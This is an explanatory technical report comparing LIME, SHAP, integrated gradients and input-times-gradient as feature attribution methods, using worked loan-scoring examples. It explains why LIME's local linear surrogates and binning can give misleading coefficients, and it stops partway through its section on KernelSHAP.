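# LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient on linear and nonlinear tasks, and why local linear surrogates fail

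## What is feature attribution, and what makes a task linear or nonlinear?

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input, or feature, contributed to the output. The features might be the entries on a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a film review. Most such explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the method computes the scores for an already trained model without changing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis. For example, a high score for debt describes how a bank's model used the debt figure, but it does not show whether paying off debts makes a person more likely to repay the next loan.

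Credit is a common example because lenders often have to give reasons. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, a comparison of attribution methods on tabular data, mentions the reason code that a lender could attach to each denied application. Suppose a bank's model f reads two numbers from an application: yearly income a and existing debt b, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It computes

f = 3a − 2b

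and the bank lends when the result is above zero. An applicant with an income of $10,000 and debts of $40,000 has a = 1 and b = 4, scores −5, and goes away without a loan. How much of that −5 is down to income, and how much to debt?

### Slope and contribution

The applicant may want to know what to change. The useful quantity is then the slope, which is how fast the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed (in calculus, the partial derivative). The slopes here are 3 for income and −2 for debt, so another $10,000 of income would raise the score by 3 points, and paying off $10,000 of debt would raise it by 2.

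The applicant may instead want to know why the score was so low. Answering that requires each feature's contribution, which is the part of the output that the explanation attributes to that feature. Contributions are measured relative to a reference input called the baseline. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its slope times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The table shows the contributions for an all-zero baseline and for a baseline of an average applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000.

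| | Income (a = 1) | Debt (b = 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | −2 | no meaning |
| Contribution, baseline a = 0, b = 0 (score 0) | +3 | −8 | −5 |
| Contribution, baseline a = 4, b = 1 (score 10) | −9 | −6 | −15 |

Income has the steeper slope. With a baseline of zero, however, debt accounts for most of the result, and income counts in the applicant's favor. With the average applicant as the baseline, income is the main reason for the refusal. All three descriptions are correct for the same model and the same person. In each of the two contribution rows, the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called completeness.

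The average applicant is probably the better baseline here, since hardly anyone applies for a loan with no income and no debts. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use the mean as the baseline for a model of loan defaults. For a linear model, their formula is the coefficient times (value − mean), which is also how much the output would drop if that feature were reset to its mean. Sarpong and Commey list several baselines: all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and references made for one kind of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Zeros can be an odd choice for raw measurements. For example, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied a network that forecasts a simple chaotic system that never reaches the all-zero state. If the modeler first subtracts the mean from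 every feature, as is common, zero and the mean become the same baseline.

Slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that grow to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second has almost ten times the slope, so new money should go there. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 of the final capital from the first and $10,000 from the second. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities also have different units. A slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a contribution in units of output. The paper uses the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) as an example. At the point (0, 0), the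 slopes are 1 and 0, while the two terms contribute 0 and 1 to the output, so x₁ ranks first by slope and x₂ ranks first by contribution.

The difference between slopes and slope-times-input scores matters in practice. In the forecasting network of Higgs and colleagues, the correlation between the signed values of the two was between −0.08 and 0.02, so someone who mistakes one for the other learns almost nothing about what they wanted to know.

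### Lines, curves and interactions

The loan model is linear, which in this field means a constant plus a weighted sum:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_D x_D

In a linear model, each feature's slope is the same everywhere. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on such a model, any attribution method that satisfies completeness and two other standard requirements must return slope times distance from the baseline. Linear models are therefore a poor test of which method is better, because all methods that meet these requirements give the same attributions when they use the same baseline.

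"Nonlinear" covers two quite different departures from this. In the milder one the function is additive but curved:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_D(x_D)

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls the separate terms of an additive model shape functions, which can be splines, polynomials or small neural networks. If we replace 3a in the loan model with 6√a, the shape function for income flattens as income rises. Raising income from $10,000 to $40,000 adds 6 points, and raising it from $40,000 to $90,000 adds another 6. The slope now depends on the applicant's income, but the contribution is still easy to define because each feature has its own term. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) uses the value of the shape function as the feature's contribution. With a baseline, we subtract the function's value at the baseline.

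Curvature breaks the link between a feature's local slope and its contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, uses a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from x = 1 on. For an input on the flat part, the slope is zero even though the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1.

The harder departure is interaction. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, says that two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions there is a simple test: differentiate once with respect to each of the two features, and if the result is not zero everywhere, they interact. The plainest case is a product,

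f(a, b) = ab

where the slope in a is b and the mixed derivative is 1. Any additive function, however curved, has a mixed derivative of zero.

When features interact, their individual contributions become debatable. Suppose a model multiplies a = 2 by b = 3 to output 6, and the baseline is zero for both features. Setting either feature to zero removes all 6 points, so crediting each with the drop caused by its removal would assign 12 points to an output of 6. Some rule has to decide how to split the shared part, and different rules are defensible. Ancona and colleagues attribute the difficulty to using one score per feature, which leaves too little freedom to describe what the features do together. They prove that none of the five methods they analyze can correctly account for the removal of every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all five agree.

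Exclusive-or is the extreme case. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is on, which for features coded 0 and 1 is a + b − 2ab. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) builds such a rule from gender and whether income exceeds $50,000. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, gets about 50% of a balanced dataset right, which is chance level. Changing either feature always changes the output, but each feature has no effect when averaged over the other, so there is no linear trend to fit.

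A function is sparse when it depends on only a few of the features it receives. Katakam's test data have 20 features, of which five or six help to determine the label. The rest are noise, and a good explanation should give them no attribution. A sparse function can be linear or nonlinear. Katakam's linear task uses five of its 20 features, so it is as sparse as the task called "sparse nonlinear". That task also mixes the categories above. One of its class scores is sin(x₀) + x₁², which is additive and curved, and another is x₂x₃ + x₄, which contains a product.

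### The task and the model

So far "the function" has meant whatever the model computes, but the data also have a function. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as the true rule from inputs to outputs that a model is learning. An attribution method has access only to the trained model, which can differ a good deal from the task even when its predictions are accurate.

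*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes a network trained on toy images that obey two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about pixels in the middle of the top row. Either rule alone is enough to get the labels right, but the network learned the corner rule in every random restart. An explanation that highlighted the top row would have identified a valid rule for the task, but not the rule the model used. When the training procedure penalized reliance on the corners, the network learned the other rule instead.

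A network's linearity can also differ from that of its data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) defines a trained network's linearity score as the share of the variance in its output that the best linear approximation captures. The loan model scores 1, and a network that computes exclusive-or scores 0 when all four input combinations are equally common. A network can learn a strongly nonlinear function from linear data, or a nearly linear one from nonlinear data. Ancona and colleagues found the second case in a very shallow network that judged the sentiment of film reviews. It treated each word almost independently of its context, and all their attribution methods agreed on that network.

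Katakam's linear task labels each example with whichever of three weighted sums is largest, after adding some random noise. The network that learns it has four hidden layers of units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. Such a network computes a function that is made of linear pieces and can bend where they meet, and ordinary training does not remove bends the task doesn't need. The trained network was 92.1% accurate on new examples but 98.8% confident on average. This overconfidence shows that the network has not simply copied the rule behind the labels, though it does not prove that the learned function is curved. "Linear task" therefore describes the data, and an attribution method that does badly on such a task may be explaining a nonlinear model.

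### Logits and probabilities

A classifier offers two outputs that one could explain. Inside, it computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes and a logit z the conversion is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and in reverse z = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is why the logit also goes by the name log-odds. The curve is S-shaped. It is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

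If the loan score is a logit and the refused applicant pays off the debts in four steps of $10,000, each step adds exactly 2 to the logit, which rises from −5 to 3. The probability of approval rises from 0.7% to 4.7%, then to 26.9%, 73.1% and 95.3%, so equal steps in the logit change the probability by between 4 and 46 percentage points. The size of each change also depends on income, because income affects the applicant's starting logit. By Friedman's definition, income and debt therefore interact in the probability but not in the logit. Whether the model is linear depends on which of these outputs the user wants to explain.

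*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains the flattening by showing that converting to a probability multiplies the slope of the class's own logit by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at p = 0.989. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) gives the example of a medical triage note with two warning signs, either of which would be enough on its own. Deleting one can lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the deleted sign seems to have hardly mattered. The same 1.7 drop in log-odds, centered on even odds, would have lowered the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

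A feature's contribution to a probability can fall even when its value rises, so *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) prefers to explain the logit. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both features start at zero. Raising x₁ alone to 50 contributes 0.5 to the probability, but if both features are raised to 100, each contributes only 0.25. Probabilities are easier to communicate, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) sees a use for both outputs, but it finds that the order of the important features changes between them. Anyone comparing two explanations should first check that they explain the same output.

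### Four methods

Four methods are common in the literature on tabular data. Input-times-gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope at the input being explained. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the feature's change along that path. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature is added to each possible group of other features. It fills in the absent features from a set of reference inputs, called the background data. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the predictions, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the input. The coefficients of this local linear surrogate are the explanation.

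Mucsányi and colleagues remark that explanations "linearize models in some way", and all four methods do return one number per feature. They compute these numbers differently, which matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On a linear model, most of that disagreement should vanish. This report examines what each of the four methods returns when the model's output curves with a feature or depends on interactions between features, which of those results are reliable, and why LIME, which explicitly fits a linear model, so often gives the worst.

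## How does LIME build its local linear model?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. For tables of numbers, however, their own software departs from the paper in several ways, some of which change what the scores mean.

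### The objective

The explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, and g can be any member of a chosen family of readable models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, π_x defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, and a weighted squared error:

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

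π_x(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies of x. For each copy, the model receives z, while the linear model receives a simplified version, z′. For a text, z′ has one entry per word, which is 1 if the copy keeps the word and 0 if not. The weights w are the scores the user sees.

The kernel width σ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with its distance from x. A copy identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

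The penalty Ω is zero for a linear model with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other, so the explanation never contains more than K features. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class. The LIME paper acknowledges that if f is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It suggests measuring how well g matches f on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

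### From samples to coefficients

In the paper's text example, LIME makes each copy of a document by deleting some of its words. Tables have no obvious equivalent to deleting a word, because a loan application, for example, can't lack an income. The library's tabular explainer instead generates new rows from statistics of the training data, as shown in its source code, which is available as Hugging Face's *lime tabular*.

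LIME first draws a sample of 5,000 rows by default, the first of which is x itself. If the features stay as raw numbers, LIME draws each one independently from a normal distribution with that feature's training mean and standard deviation. The samples therefore center on the training mean, not on x. For the refused loan application, most rows would describe applicants who earn around $40,000 and owe around $10,000. The `sample_around_instance` option moves the center to x, but LIME's documentation lists it as off by default, and the code ignores it when LIME sorts the features into bins, which is the default. Drawing each feature separately also loses any correlation between them, so some rows may describe very unlikely applicants.

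LIME then runs the model on every row. In classification mode, the model must return a probability for each class. The code rejects a single column of outputs and prints a warning if the outputs for a row do not sum to 1. A user can explain the logit instead by supplying it in regression mode, which accepts any number.

Next, LIME weights the rows by their closeness to x. The library's kernel is

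√exp(−d² / ν²) = exp(−d² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.75 × √D

where d is the Euclidean distance from x, ν is the kernel width and D is the number of features. For raw features, LIME measures distance in standard deviations. The loan model's two features give a width of 1.06, and the 20 features in Katakam's tests give 3.35. Because of the square root, a given width reaches further in the library than in the paper's formula: ν has the same effect as σ = 1.41ν.

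The regression is LIME's last step, and its code is in uithub's text copy of the repository. Before the final fit, LIME reduces the features to the number the user asked for, ten by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, LIME adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. Otherwise it fits a model to all of them once and keeps those with the largest product of coefficient and input value. It then fits a ridge regression to the selected features. Ridge regression is least squares plus a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them slightly toward zero. LIME returns the coefficients in order of absolute size, the weighted R² of the fit, and the linear model's prediction for x.

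On data with 20 features, LIME gives ten of them no score unless the user raises the default limit of ten, so a test that counts attribution on noise features will depend on this setting.

### Raw and binned features

By default, the tabular explainer divides each continuous feature into four bins at its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. To generate a row, it picks a bin for each feature with probability proportional to the number of training rows in that bin, then draws a value within the bin from a truncated normal distribution. The model receives these values, but the regression receives only a 1 or 0 for each feature, indicating whether its value falls in the same bin as x's.

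The squared distance d² is now the number of features in a different bin from x. With the default width, a row that shares no bin with x still has a weight of 0.41, so the neighborhood is hardly local.

A binned coefficient estimates how much the output changes, on average, because the feature lies in x's bin rather than in another one. Categorical features work the same way, with "same value" in place of "same bin". The project's tutorial on nbviewer checks one such coefficient for a mushroom classifier. LIME gave a foul odor a coefficient of about 0.25 toward "poisonous". Replacing the foul odor with each of the other odors, and weighting the results by how common each odor is, lowered the average probability of "poisonous" by 0.23, from 1.0 to 0.77. The tutorial notes that this check changes only the odor, whereas LIME's samples change all the features at once.

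If the user switches binning off, LIME standardizes the features before the regression, so a raw coefficient is the estimated change in output per standard deviation of the feature. To get a contribution, the user has to multiply this slope by the distance between x and the baseline, in standard deviations. When LIME has to choose ten features from a longer list, it ranks them by this product, with the training mean as the baseline, but it prints only the coefficients.

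The loan model f = 3a − 2b shows how far apart these numbers can be. Suppose income has a standard deviation of 3 and debt of 1, both in units of $10,000, and LIME explains the score itself. Suppose also that the sampled incomes in the four bins average 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the sampled debts 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2.5. The table leaves out sampling noise and the ridge penalty, which would change its figures very little.

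| | Income (a = 1) | Debt (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the model | +3 | −2 |
| Raw LIME coefficient | +9 | −2 |
| Raw coefficient × distance from the mean | 9 × (−1) = −9 | −2 × 3 = −6 |
| Binned LIME coefficient | −12 | −4 |

The raw coefficient for income is +9, so someone who mistook it for a contribution would conclude that income was the application's strongest point. After the multiplication it becomes −9, the same contribution calculated earlier with the mean baseline.

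The binned coefficient already has the sign of a contribution because it compares the applicant's bin with the others. The lowest income bin averages 1 and the other three average 5, so the coefficient is 3 × (1 − 5) = −12. It is only a rough contribution because LIME treats all values in a bin alike. The applicant owes $40,000, but the average in the top debt bin is $25,000, so LIME gives debt −4 instead of −6.

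The developers knew of some of these problems. Their to-do list in the repository includes finding better ways to sample tabular data and better alternatives to binning. They also wrote there that features on different scales make regression explanations hard to interpret.

### What theory guarantees for a linear model

When f is linear and LIME uses raw features, the surrogate can reproduce f exactly, so least squares recovers the true slopes regardless of the kernel width or where the samples lie. Only the ridge penalty and the limit on the number of features can prevent this. If LIME bins the features, recovery is no longer guaranteed, because a sum of yes-or-no terms cannot reproduce a straight line.

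In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what a simplified version of binned LIME returns. They assumed that f is linear, the samples follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, the bins are the quantiles of that distribution, and there is no ridge penalty. They also weighted each sample by its actual distance from x, whereas the library counts mismatched bins. Under these assumptions, as the number of samples grows, each coefficient approaches the model's true coefficient times a factor, so the coefficients of features that the model does not use approach zero.

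This proportionality is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because each feature has its own factor. In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg used f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further features that the model ignored. With a kernel width of 1, LIME correctly gave the ignored features coefficients of about zero, but it gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ one of about −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ disappeared while that of x₁ did not. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

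The cancellation has a simple cause. A binned coefficient depends on the difference between the feature's weighted average inside x's bin and its weighted average outside. After weighting, the samples form a bell curve centered somewhere between the training mean and x, and a wider kernel moves the center toward the mean. If the center reaches the midpoint of the bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, however steep the slope. For a feature with sampling mean μ and variance s², and a bin with midpoint m, this happens when

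ν² = s² (x − m) / (m − μ)

Such a width exists whenever the midpoint lies between the mean and x.

The same analysis shows that the surrogate's prediction for x generally differs from f(x), even though f is linear, so LIME's scores do not satisfy completeness.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then analyzed the library's actual sampling and weighting. They still assumed many samples, no ridge penalty and no feature selection. They also assumed continuous features, an input inside the range of the training data, and a model with bounded output on that range. Ignoring the ridge penalty has little effect at the default settings, because a penalty of 1 is tiny next to an error summed over 5,000 samples. Ignoring feature selection matters more when the data has over ten features. The paper gives the default width as √(0.75D), about 15% more than the 0.75√D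 in the code, but its theorems hold for any positive width.

For a linear model, they found that the coefficient of each feature is

true coefficient × (average in x's bin − average of the other bins' averages)

which is the calculation behind the last row of the table. The kernel width does not appear. With the library's weights, all samples outside x's bin for a given feature receive the same discount for that mismatch, so a different width cannot change their average. The effect of width on linear models in the earlier paper thus came from its simplified weights, and the default algorithm does not share it.

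The number of bins can still make LIME give a coefficient of zero to a feature the model uses. Take a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10, and an input where it equals 1. With four bins, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5, and the other bins average −0.83. LIME multiplies the true coefficient by the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one, which averages 0, as do the other four together, so LIME's coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear model with ten features, and all ten LIME coefficients became nearly zero when they went from four bins to five. KernelSHAP, a related method that doesn't use bins, would multiply each true coefficient by the feature's exact distance from its mean.

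Two applicants whose features fall in the same bins receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. But a small change that moves a feature across a bin boundary can abruptly alter the explanation.

Part of this theory extends to nonlinear models. For any bounded f, a feature that f does not depend on gets a coefficient of zero in the large-sample limit, though estimates from 5,000 samples scatter around zero. If f is additive, each feature's coefficient equals the average of its shape function in x's bin minus the average over the other bins, so the kernel width again cancels out.

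When features interact, the width no longer cancels. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, on data about wine and varied the width. Some coefficients changed sign, so the same feature of the same wine could count for or against the prediction depending on the width, which few users change. The researchers recommend large widths, which avoid the worst of this behavior, and consider the default satisfactory. But a large width also makes the explanation less local, and locality was the reason for fitting a linear model.

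The results for linear models also apply only when the explained output is linear. Logistic regression has a linear logit, but by default LIME explains its probability, which is nonlinear.

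## How do SHAP, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient divide up a prediction?

Unlike LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Input-times-gradient approximates this division with a single slope per feature. It takes by far the least compute of the three, but it makes errors on nonlinear models that the other two correct.

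### Input-times-gradient

The score of feature i is

x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

with the slope taken at the input being explained. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, computes the slopes for all features at once. An explanation therefore takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, found that multiplying slopes by inputs gave much better image heatmaps than the slopes alone. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the feature were set to zero. The estimate is exact if the model is a straight line between zero and the feature's value. But they wrote the paper mainly to present a rival method, DeepLIFT, and used input-times-gradient mostly to show what goes wrong when an explanation relies on slopes.

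For the loan model f = 3a − 2b and the refused applicant (a = 1, b = 4), input-times-gradient gives scores of +3 and −8, which are the contributions from a baseline of zero. The formula always implies this baseline, whether or not zero makes sense for the data. Katakam uses the plain formula but standardizes the features first, so zero is each feature's mean.

The best-known failure is saturation, where the output has stopped responding to a feature that helped to raise it. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, which is the operation that most simple networks apply in their hidden layers. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the 2017 paper on DeepLIFT, describes a small network equivalent to

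f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the two features until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 both slopes are zero, so input-times-gradient gives both features a score of zero, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Resetting one feature at a time also gives each a score of zero, because the other keeps the output at 1. Similarly, if a bank requires one guarantor and an applicant has two, removing either one leaves the requirement met.

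Input-times-gradient can also give far too much credit. The DeepLIFT paper's example is ReLU(x − 10), which is zero up to x = 10 and then rises. At x = 9.99 the score is 0. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so the score is 10.01.

How often this matters depends on the model. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the DeepLIFT paper found that input-times-gradient did about as well as integrated gradients, and inferred that neither problem was common there. On simulated DNA, however, the input-times-gradient scores jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a known pattern well enough, and then barely distinguished good matches from better ones. To illustrate the problem, Shrikumar and colleagues also show a single DNA sequence that a network classified correctly because it contained two patterns. Input-times-gradient highlighted only one of them.

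### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For the two guarantors, integrated gradients starts with both features at zero and raises them together along a straight line. Both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so each averages ½. Each feature therefore scores ½, and the scores add up to 1, the total change in the prediction.

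The proof of completeness is short. Let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the model's output at fraction t of the way along the line. Then h(0) = f(x′), h(1) = f(x), and by the chain rule

h′(t) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into f(x) − f(x′) and the right side into the sum of the integrated-gradients scores. This step requires f to be continuous and to have slopes almost everywhere, which holds for the usual networks. A ReLU network has no slope at its kinks, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the network's scores match those of smooth approximations to it.

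Completeness guarantees that when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature receives the whole change in output, but when several features differ, it determines only the sum of their attributions.

#### Steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at m points along the line:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the only point is the input, and the formula reduces to input-times-gradient measured from the baseline. More steps make the result more accurate when the function saturates. For the one-feature function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the correct total is 1. One step gives 0, five steps give 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96.

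Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They advise users to check that the scores sum to roughly f(x) − f(x′) and to add steps if they don't. The check takes little computation, but errors in different features' scores can cancel, so a correct sum does not prove that every score is accurate. Captum's implementation for PyTorch uses 50 steps by default and can return the difference between the sum and f(x) − f(x′) along with the scores.

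#### Baseline and path

The choice of baseline can change the result completely. In the one-feature example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score from 1 to 0, because the whole path from baseline to input then lies on the flat part of the function. Both scores satisfy completeness. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so if the baseline is the average applicant, integrated gradients can never attribute any part of a prediction to an average income.

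Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image. They point out that a near-zero score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the artifacts of that picture would then appear in the explanation. Tables of measurements seldom have an equivalent of the black image. Captum uses an all-zero baseline unless the user supplies another.

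The straight line is also a choice. Suppose a bank sets a credit limit at the smaller of two figures, one based on income and the other on collateral:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂)

With a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), x₁ stays below x₂ along the straight line, so x₁ gets the full credit of 1 and x₂ gets none. If we instead raise x₁ first and then x₂, the output stays at zero while x₁ rises, then increases as x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. The proof of completeness works for any smooth or piecewise smooth path, so we can't use it to decide which path is right.

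The main argument for the straight line is symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. The straight line is the only path that always gives symmetric features equal scores when their values and baselines are equal, though the 2017 paper notes that an average over several paths can also do this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a class of attribution methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, a score of zero for unused features, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

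Someone might still object to how the credit limit is divided. At (2.99, 3) income gets all the attribution, and at (3.01, 3) collateral gets all of it, although the limit has hardly changed. The DeepLIFT paper argues that this kind of all-or-nothing split is misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for one split over another "somewhat subjective".

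### Shapley values

In the credit limit example, averaging the attributions from the two paths that change one feature at a time gives each feature ½. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

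With M features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is how much the output changes when i joins the group. The calculation is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders.

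Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with just one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both symptoms, two orders are possible:

| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough first | −3 | +5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1 | +1 | 2 |

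Each order starts at v(no features) and ends at v(all features), so the intermediate values cancel when the contributions are added. Every row therefore sums to v(all features) − v(no features), and so does the row of averages, which proves completeness.

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each feature one score and add up the scores of the features that are present. They also prove that Shapley values are the only such scores that satisfy completeness, give absent features zero, and are consistent. Consistency means that if we change a model so that a feature adds at least as much to every group of other features as before, its score does not fall. The theorem takes v as given, so it does not determine what "absent" should mean.

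People recruited online also divided the credit in the sickness example and in a story about three men who earned money according to the best score among them. Their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence about what people consider a fair division, but it does not show that SHAP describes a network more accurately. The story about sharing money also somewhat favors SHAP, which uses a method designed for that purpose.

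With a single baseline, Shapley values depend only on mixed inputs, in which each feature has either its actual value or its baseline value, while integrated gradients use only points on the line between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that some mixed inputs are unlike anything the network saw in training, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Points on the line can be unrealistic too. For example, one could represent an applicant who is halfway between renting and owning a home.

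### What is an absent feature?

Most models require a value for every feature, so computing v(S) means filling in the absent ones somehow. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options:

- **Single baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). Absent features take their values from one reference input.
- **Background data:** v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over the rows z. Absent features take their values from each background row in turn, regardless of the values of the present features.
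- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output over the kind of inputs that share the present features' values.

On a linear model, a single baseline at the mean gives the same scores as the background data. On a nonlinear model the scores can differ, because the average output may not equal the output at the average input. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the output is 1. If half of the background rows have x = 0 and half have x = 2, the average output is ½, so the feature scores 1 − ½ = ½. The mean of these rows is x = 1, where the output is also 1, so using it as the single baseline gives the feature a score of 0.

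The conditional option can give a different answer even on a linear model. Suppose that people with higher incomes tend to borrow more. Applicants who earn $10,000 owe $5,000 on average, and applicants who owe $40,000 earn $85,000 on average. The refused applicant's scores are then:

| | v(neither) | v(income only) | v(debt only) | v(both) | Income score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
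| Background data, or the mean as single baseline | 10 | 1 | 4 | −5 | −9 | −6 |
| Conditional | 10 | 2 | 17.5 | −5 | −15.25 | +0.25 |

In the second row, the debt counts slightly in the applicant's favor because a debt of $40,000 usually indicates a high income. Even if the model ignored debt and computed only 3a, the conditional option would give debt a score of +6.75. Conditional scores therefore partly reflect the applicants in the data, while the scores in the first row reflect only how the model responds to its inputs. However, filling in absent features from background data can produce unlikely combinations, such as this applicant's very low income with someone else's very large debt. The conditional option avoids them but requires estimating how the absent features depend on every possible group of present ones. The two options agree in general only if the features are independent.

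Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional option, then simplify it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the background-data option. If the model is also linear, a single baseline at the mean is enough. The general-purpose explainer in the SHAP library fills in absent features from background data, so, as with LIME, the standard software computes something other than the paper's definition. A user who reports "SHAP values" should therefore say which background data they used.

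### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. It makes copies of x in which some features keep their values and the others take background values. It then fits

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i z′_i

to the outputs, where z′_i is 1 if feature i kept its value and 0 if not. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every possible combination, has no penalty on the coefficients, and gives a copy that keeps k of the M features the weight

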